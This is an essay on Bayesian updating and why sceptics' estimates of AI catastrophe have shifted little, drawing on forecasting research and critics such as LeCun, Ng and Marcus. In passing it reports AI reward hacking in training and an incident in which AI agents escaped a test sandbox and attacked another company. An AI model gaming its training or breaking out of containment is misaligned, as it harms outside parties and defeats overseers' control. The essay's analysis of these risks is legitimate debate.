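Most sceptics should expect to become slightly less worried over time, as their predictions come true. Carlsmith lists developments that might comfort them, including a slump in AI progress, better ways of understanding what happens inside AI models, and no signs of AI systems deceiving people or cheating in training. But OpenAI's training rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, so critics who were counting on seeing no such signs should be somewhat more worried than in 2023.

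There are exceptions, and Carlsmith illustrates one with an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There will be a sign a mile downstream if there is no waterfall. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive.

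Someone who thinks AGI is likely but not certain, and probably safe, is in a similar position. Their estimate should rise as AGI gets closer, but only by a limited amount. If they gave AGI a 50% chance this century and thought AI could cause a catastrophe only if AGI arrived, becoming certain of AGI would only double their estimate, say from 0.01% to 0.02%. To get near 10%, they would have to change their mind about whether AGI is dangerous.

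None of this is a reason to keep a bad estimate. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if they built it. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his figure. The *p*/*q* bound implies that he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance. He wasn't sure that new evidence justified the change, and concluded that when an old number was wrong, it is better to say "oops" than to protect it for consistency.

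### Why one person's record can't settle the matter

Economists have a test of whether people change their minds by the right amount, but it can't catch a critic who moves too little on a single question. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures a person's movement by squaring each change in their probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability. This is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the person is sure either way. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

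In their example, someone watches two coin tosses to see whether both are heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time, it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

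The result implies that worriers should expect to revise their p(doom) much more than sceptics. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that people should often change their estimate by a percentage point. For someone at 20%, the expected movement by the time the question is settled is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is equivalent to 1,600 one-point changes. For someone at 0.01%, it is about 0.0001, equivalent to one such change. As a reader of that post objected, the evidence needn't arrive in small, even steps, so no one can use these figures as a schedule for updating. But never changing an estimate of 20% still looks much odder than never changing one of 0.01%.

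Even the sceptic's one change is misleading, because nearly all of the expected movement comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance that catastrophe happens and their estimate jumps to almost 100%. If it never happens, a perfectly rational sceptic may hardly change their estimate.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single record with very little movement can't show that someone is failing to follow Bayes' rule. Their example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. If he has an even chance of getting through 100 days without one, each quiet day raises his chances by about half a percentage point. After 100 quiet days, an observer has gone from 50% to certainty with a total movement of about 0.0026. The expected movement was 0.25, almost a hundred times as much, even though the observer followed Bayes' rule throughout.

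The test is better at catching people who move too much. Someone who starts at 50% should have no more than a 5% chance of ever accumulating movement above 5, so a person who keeps swinging between extremes will eventually fail. Smith's jump from about 1% to 10% isn't suspicious by this standard. Under the *p*/*q* bound, the chance of such a jump is at most 10%, so it is unusual but could easily happen to a careful person.

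Someone who ignores a piece of evidence can also pass, because their record looks the same as that of someone who never saw it. If a critic had never read about the July attack, no one could tell from their numbers.

Researchers can get round these problems by combining many people's forecasts on many questions. Augenblick and Rabin did this with more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% *more* movement than there should have been. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If critics of AI risk react the same way, they may have taken the July attack too lightly, but only if it was strong evidence. The critics and the worriers disagree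 about whether it was.

Nobody can combine p(doom) estimates in this way yet, because they all concern roughly the same event, its outcome is still unknown, and most of the critics have given at most one figure.

### Can an estimate be firmer than the argument behind it?

The discussion so far has taken the starting estimates as given, but a separate argument suggests that the smallest ones were too low from the beginning, whatever has happened since.

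It comes from a debate about particle physics. In 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, a huge machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, was about to start work, and some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had good arguments that it wouldn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when a report puts a disaster at one in a billion, that is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

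P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When an argument puts the risk of catastrophe near zero, the chance that the argument is wrong can add far more to the total risk. Suppose a critic's argument implies that an AI catastrophe is impossible. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 2% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total probability is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. That is 10,000 times Andrew Ng's 1 in 10,000,000. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, because his argument rules out catastrophe only if he is right that the fear is a category error.

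Assuming a 5% chance of a flaw isn't harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. Hard science also goes wrong when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. An argument made in a newsletter or an interview about a technology that nobody has built yet is probably less reliable than a biomedical paper or the Castle Bravo calculation.

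A critic can reduce the problem by having several independent arguments. The physicists did this for black holes by arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars still showed that the danger was negligible. If a critic had three independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, all three would fail about 1 time in 8,000. If the risk of catastrophe were then 2%, the overall probability would be about 1 in 400,000. LeCun's premises about AI look a little like this, but they aren't fully independent, because if AI improved much faster than he expects, engineers would also have less time to get the guardrails right.

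The obvious reply is that the 2% is a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" how risky the collider would be if its safety argument failed. If the 2% were 0.002%, the result would fall from 0.1% to 0.0001%. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad makes a related complaint about arguments for the importance of the far future. He says anyone who gives a sizeable probability to an implausible claim should support it with extensive argument rather than "manufactured probabilities", since people can always name more unlikely disasters.

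The history of collider safety supports him in one respect, because it shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

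But people can make up small numbers as easily as large ones. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky retells how the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s as a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Fermi later built the first reactor. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. He also warns that listing all the steps an event requires, but not the other ways it could happen, can make almost anything look improbable, as in Ng's calculation for the Senate.

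For the case where their own argument is wrong, a critic could sensibly replace the assumed 2% with the estimate of informed people who don't rely on that argument. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Multiplying these by a 5% chance that the argument is flawed gives about 0.02% and 0.15%. This is still crude, because some of the forecasters may have relied on the same flawed argument.

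The argument therefore counts strongly against an estimate like 1 in 10,000,000 but only weakly against one like 0.1% or 0.5%. Someone who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being right, but accepts the 5% and the 2%, should still raise Ng's figure about a thousandfold, to 0.01%. The argument gives nobody a reason to go as high as 10%. It should also lower the estimates of people who are 99.9% sure of doom, since their argument may be flawed too.

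### What would an update look like?

A critic whose estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.1% would probably still say "close to zero", so it makes more sense to look at the beliefs the estimate is based on.

A shorter timeline to AGI is one reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a critic used to expect AGI in 2080 and now expects it in 2040. If they think AGI carries a small, constant risk each year after it arrives, the period of danger before 2100 has grown from 20 years to 60, and their estimate for the century should have tripled. If it hasn't, they need a reason, such as greater confidence in the people who will control AGI.

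Critics can also name warning signs in advance, which lets readers infer a minimum estimate even from someone who refuses to give one. If a critic says that an AI escaping its developer's control for a month would raise their estimate above 1%, and gives that a 5% chance by 2030, their current estimate should be at least 0.05%. Ord and colleagues suggest a similar check for risk assessments in general. If the reasoning also predicts how often smaller disasters should happen, people can compare that prediction with how often they do.

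The premises matter most, because a critic can give one up without changing their conclusion, as LeCun did when he made an exception for mathematics and software. In his calculation, Ng put the chance that other AI systems would fail to catch a rogue one at less than 1 in 100. If he now put it at 1 in 2, his result would be fifty times higher, at 1 in 200,000, and he could still truthfully call it "vanishingly small".

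## Why have most of the figures moved so little?

The estimates have moved so little partly because even a tenfold rise in a tiny number leaves it close to zero. But some critics also made predictions that have held up poorly, and they sound as confident as ever. People usually explain this in one of five ways.

| Why the estimate stays put | What we should see if this is right |
|---|---|
| Events haven't touched the premises behind it | The critic can name an event that would change it |
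| The critic reads incidents as bad engineering or management | No incident short of a disaster counts |
| The critic has money or a career at stake | Views shift with jobs and investments |
| The critic has taken a public position | The critic explains away failed predictions |
| The figure expresses opposition and was never a forecast | The critic uses the same words for claims with very different odds |

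### Have events touched the premises?

The clearest statements of what would change a person's mind come from the forecasters who listed such events in advance for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Andreessen can't make such a list, because no event could count against his claim that AI isn't alive.

Marcus has at least said what kind of argument he is waiting for. In June 2023 he told AFP that extinction didn't worry him much "at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete", as CGTN reported. In September 2026 he was still asking for a detailed account of how machines would kill everyone. A good enough account should therefore move him. But his estimate rose in 2025 because of Elon Musk's carelessness instead, so people don't always know in advance what will change their minds.

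LeCun made two claims in June 2023 that events could test. One was that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company from inside such a test. This doesn't contradict his literal claim, since OpenAI was testing the agents rather than releasing them. But a sandbox is meant to let a system fail without hurting anyone outside, and this one didn't prevent that harm.

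He also claimed that the industry would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years. He agreed with people who called these models unsafe, but said they weren't the future. In late 2026, the leading companies were still building their agents on them. This badly weakens one of his reasons for not worrying, but his confidence hasn't visibly dropped.

Steven Pinker's record looks similar in the account given by Alexander, his opponent in the argument. Alexander says Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent. The 2022 debate was partly about whether larger models would stop failing at sums like adding one trophy to two, and GPT-4 could do them. Pinker still argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. That argument doesn't depend on his earlier doubts about progress, so he can keep it even if those doubts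 were wrong.

Untouched premises are therefore a good explanation for Andreessen and for many of the forecasters, but only a partial one for LeCun.

### Blaming the engineers

LeCun blamed the July attack on leaky sandboxes, and Huang calls AI safety an engineering problem. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first AI PhDs, in 1979, and teaches at Stanford, takes a similar view. He discussed the incidents with Lehmann (2026) in October 2026, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He accepted that agents are more dangerous than chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but can't bite. But he still called the fear that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", and thought people should worry instead about problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

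Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, gives the best version of this reading. He asks readers to imagine engineers removing the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes from cars, crashing them, and concluding from the damage that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most alarming AI incidents are like this. He has a point about the July attack, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its models. But OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents off the internet, and they got out and attacked someone else's systems.

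A critic who always blames the engineering could dismiss any incident that people survive, because almost every accident has a cause an engineer could have fixed. Hanania doesn't seem to go that far. He adds that the dangers of new technologies usually show up quickly, since people died as soon as there were cars, trains and planes. He presumably finds it reassuring that AI agents have caused nothing comparable. If so, a series of deaths should worry him, even if it fell far short of a disaster for humanity.

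Blaming management can even raise a critic's estimate. Marcus raised his p(doom) because he thought xAI was careless. LeCun also thinks AI companies are bad at security, so to keep his estimate low, he must believe they will improve before their systems become much more dangerous.

### Who gains from calm, and who gains from alarm?

LeCun's change of employer helps test whether self-interest explains his view. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which was giving many of its models away, and he opposed licensing rules that would have made this harder. Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that Meta had joined the open-source camp. LeCun now runs AMI Labs and holds the same opinion. At the VivaTech fair in 2026 he called it "medieval obscurantist" to block language models as dangerous, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said that email had brought spam and scams, and that people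 had fixed those problems.

This is a weak test, because the same opinion served both companies' interests. Strict rules on open models would have hurt Meta, and AMI Labs benefits if customers doubt the potential of language models. A better test would be what LeCun would say if he worked for a company that benefited from alarm about AI.

The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study are a better comparison. Most were superforecasters with no obvious commercial reason to dismiss the danger, yet they hardly changed their estimates either. Financial interest may still influence Andreessen or Huang, but people can stick to their estimates without it.

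Critics make the same accusation against those who warn of AI catastrophe. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen divided these people into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", Bruce Yandle's terms for the two groups that gain from a ban on selling alcohol. The Baptists believe in the ban, while the bootleggers profit because it removes their legal competitors. Andreessen's bootleggers are AI companies that hope alarm will lead to rules that protect them from smaller rivals.

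Others say that AI companies use fear to sell their products. Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reports that Huang asked a Goldman Sachs conference, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" LeCun said chief executives had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity. Paris Marx, a technology critic outside the industry, made the same charge, as the title *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* suggests. Marcus extends the charge to campaigners, and estimates that the people he calls doomers have raised perhaps a billion dollars.

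Anthropic has partly answered this. It told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that the transparency rules he wanted would apply to Anthropic too. But a rule that covers every company can still be harder for a small one to afford.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out a bigger problem with the claim that alarm is marketing. The warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. The article accepts that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, but adds that this doesn't make their warnings wrong. Coxon's opponents went further in questioning his motives. Townhall, a conservative site, brought up scholarships he had received from non-profits with anti-AI donors.

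A vested interest makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose the head of a chip company would dismiss the danger 95% of the time if it were tiny and 90% of the time if it were large. The dismissal then has a Bayes factor of 95/90, or about 1.06, in favour of a tiny danger. A listener should give it almost no weight, but shouldn't become more worried because of it. The same goes for a warning from someone who is using it to raise money. We learn more when people speak against their own interests, as a chip company's chief executive would by announcing that AI might kill everyone.

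### How do experts defend a failed forecast?

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which covered almost 20 years, is the best-known study of how experts react when they turn out to be wrong. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes for each political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, and he waited to see what happened. The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time.

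He also compared how far experts changed their views with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, gives the results for those Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and criticized their own.

| | Hedgehogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the required change they made when wrong | 19% | 59% |
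| Share of the required change they made when right | 80% | 60% |

If Bayes' rule required an expert to drop from 80% confidence in a theory to 50%, a typical hedgehog would drop only to about 74%, while a fox would drop to about 62%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

Tetlock catalogued seven defences that experts used to avoid changing their views:

- The forecast hadn't had a fair test.
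- An unlikely shock from outside had interfered.
- It had almost come true.
- It was right, but the timing was off.
- Nobody can predict such things anyway.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

Several remarks in the AI debate resemble these. When LeCun says the sandboxes were horribly designed, he is in effect saying that the attack wasn't a fair test of whether people can control AI. He could also say he was wrong only about when the industry would abandon language models, and he may turn out to be right.

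People who warn of catastrophe can also defend their views if none occurs. Ajeya Cotra said the July attack felt more than halfway to a takeover, which treats a near miss as almost a hit. Smith thinks we should act as if the more worried forecasters were right, so he can later say that he made the safer mistake. Amodei says the danger depends on which path people take, so if nothing terrible happens, he can say that they took the right one. That may well be true, but it means that a safe outcome could never show his warning was mistaken.

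A defence on Tetlock's list can still be right, and the sandboxes really were leaky. People show bias when they apply a defence selectively. LeCun comes close to this with his turbojet comparison, since he credits engineering in general for the safety of jets but blames particular engineers for the failure of the sandboxes.

Tetlock's findings also raise doubts about warnings of catastrophe. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs did worse mainly because they predicted too much change, and that experts in general overestimated the likelihood of rare events. Imagining a scenario in detail also made people think it more likely, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. That could have happened to Smith, who raised his estimate after working through how somebody might use an agent to start a pandemic. Tetlock's experts also remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been,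 so the earlier estimates that Smith and Marcus both supplied from memory may be distorted.

The effect of public commitment is harder to judge. Bayes' rule requires a particular change only if a critic has said how likely an event was under their own view and under the rival one, and LeCun and Andreessen don't seem to have published such numbers. FRI's sceptics also hardly changed their estimates, although probably few of them had as much public reputation at stake as LeCun.

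### Was the figure ever a forecast?

Huang said in July 2026 that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and he used the same words for the claim that AI will destroy half of American jobs. Hardly anyone would give those two events similar odds, so his phrase makes more sense as a rejection of alarm than as an estimate. The same is probably true of Booch's oxygen comparison. Some people who give high figures, such as 10%, may also mean mainly that the risk should be taken seriously.

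Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. She also asked whether everyone in this debate believes what they say. She suggested that their fortunes and bunkers may make technology executives feel safer than they are, so even a sincere estimate of the risk could be too low.

Marcus thinks extinction unlikely but wants more regulation, as Moriarty reported. If low estimates were only a way of opposing the safety movement, he should oppose regulation too. He also raised his estimate when his reasons changed, as a forecaster should.

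Some of Tetlock's experts might have claimed that they wanted to influence events or impress reporters rather than be accurate. LeCompte reports that this motive had no apparent connection with their accuracy. So even if Huang meant his remark as a slogan, we can't infer that he has a more careful private estimate.

### The people who left the group

People who become worried stop counting as critics, so the remaining critics seem to have changed their views less than the original group did. Suppose 20 well-known people dismissed the danger in 2023 and five later changed their minds. A journalist who looked for sceptics in 2026 would find the other 15 and might report that none of them had changed their minds.

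Yoshua Bengio may be an early example. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a summary of the 2023 Munk Debate by someone on Bengio's side, reports that he was convinced superintelligence was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He apparently never gave a near-zero figure, but a 2021 list of sceptics might have included him. By the time compilers were collecting estimates, he was arguing against LeCun. Eliezer Yudkowsky changed sides much earlier. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes him as a defector from the optimists' camp.

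The media probably strengthen the effect. Tetlock found that more overconfident forecasters tended to get more media attention, and that the media preferred decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. They are probably less interested in a critic who has drifted from 0.1% to 2% and isn't sure why.

Selection can't explain why LeCun in particular hasn't moved. It can explain why he seems typical.

Some very high estimates have been just as steady. In *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t the answer*, Shin repeats a New York Times point that some doomers believed in an existential catastrophe long before AI became this advanced. The arithmetic also helps keep their estimates steady. Someone who is 99.9% sure of doom should fall only to 99% after seeing reassuring evidence with a Bayes factor of one tenth. Their arguments about how a superintelligence would behave are also hard to test on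 today's systems. If steadiness is a sign of bias in LeCun, it should count against Yudkowsky too.

### Which explanations fit best?

Most of the figures seem to have moved so little mainly because the premises behind them remain untouched, and because even doubling a very small number leaves it small. These reasons explain why FRI's sceptics hardly changed their estimates, even though they had little to gain from keeping them, but not why LeCun remained confident after the industry kept using language models.

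The next most plausible explanation is that these critics blame incidents on bad engineering. LeCun has given this reason himself, and Huang's remarks about safety suggest a similar view. For LeCun, it is about as plausible that he is defending a position he took in public. We can't tell from the record which is true, because he would blame bad sandboxes for the attack whether he sincerely thought they caused it or was protecting his reputation. We could tell if he had said beforehand which incidents would count as evidence against his view, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

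The idea that the figure was never a forecast fits some of the bluntest dismissals, such as Huang's and Booch's, but not Marcus or the forecasters. Even for Huang it is uncertain, since someone who is sure the danger is zero might also call it nonsense.

Self-interest has the weakest support as a reason estimates stay low, because there is no clear case of a critic's view changing with a job or an investment. It could still have helped make the estimates low in the first place, but people also choose work and investments that suit what they already believe. Andreessen's public statements, for example, would probably sound the same whether his AI investments led to his optimism or resulted from it.
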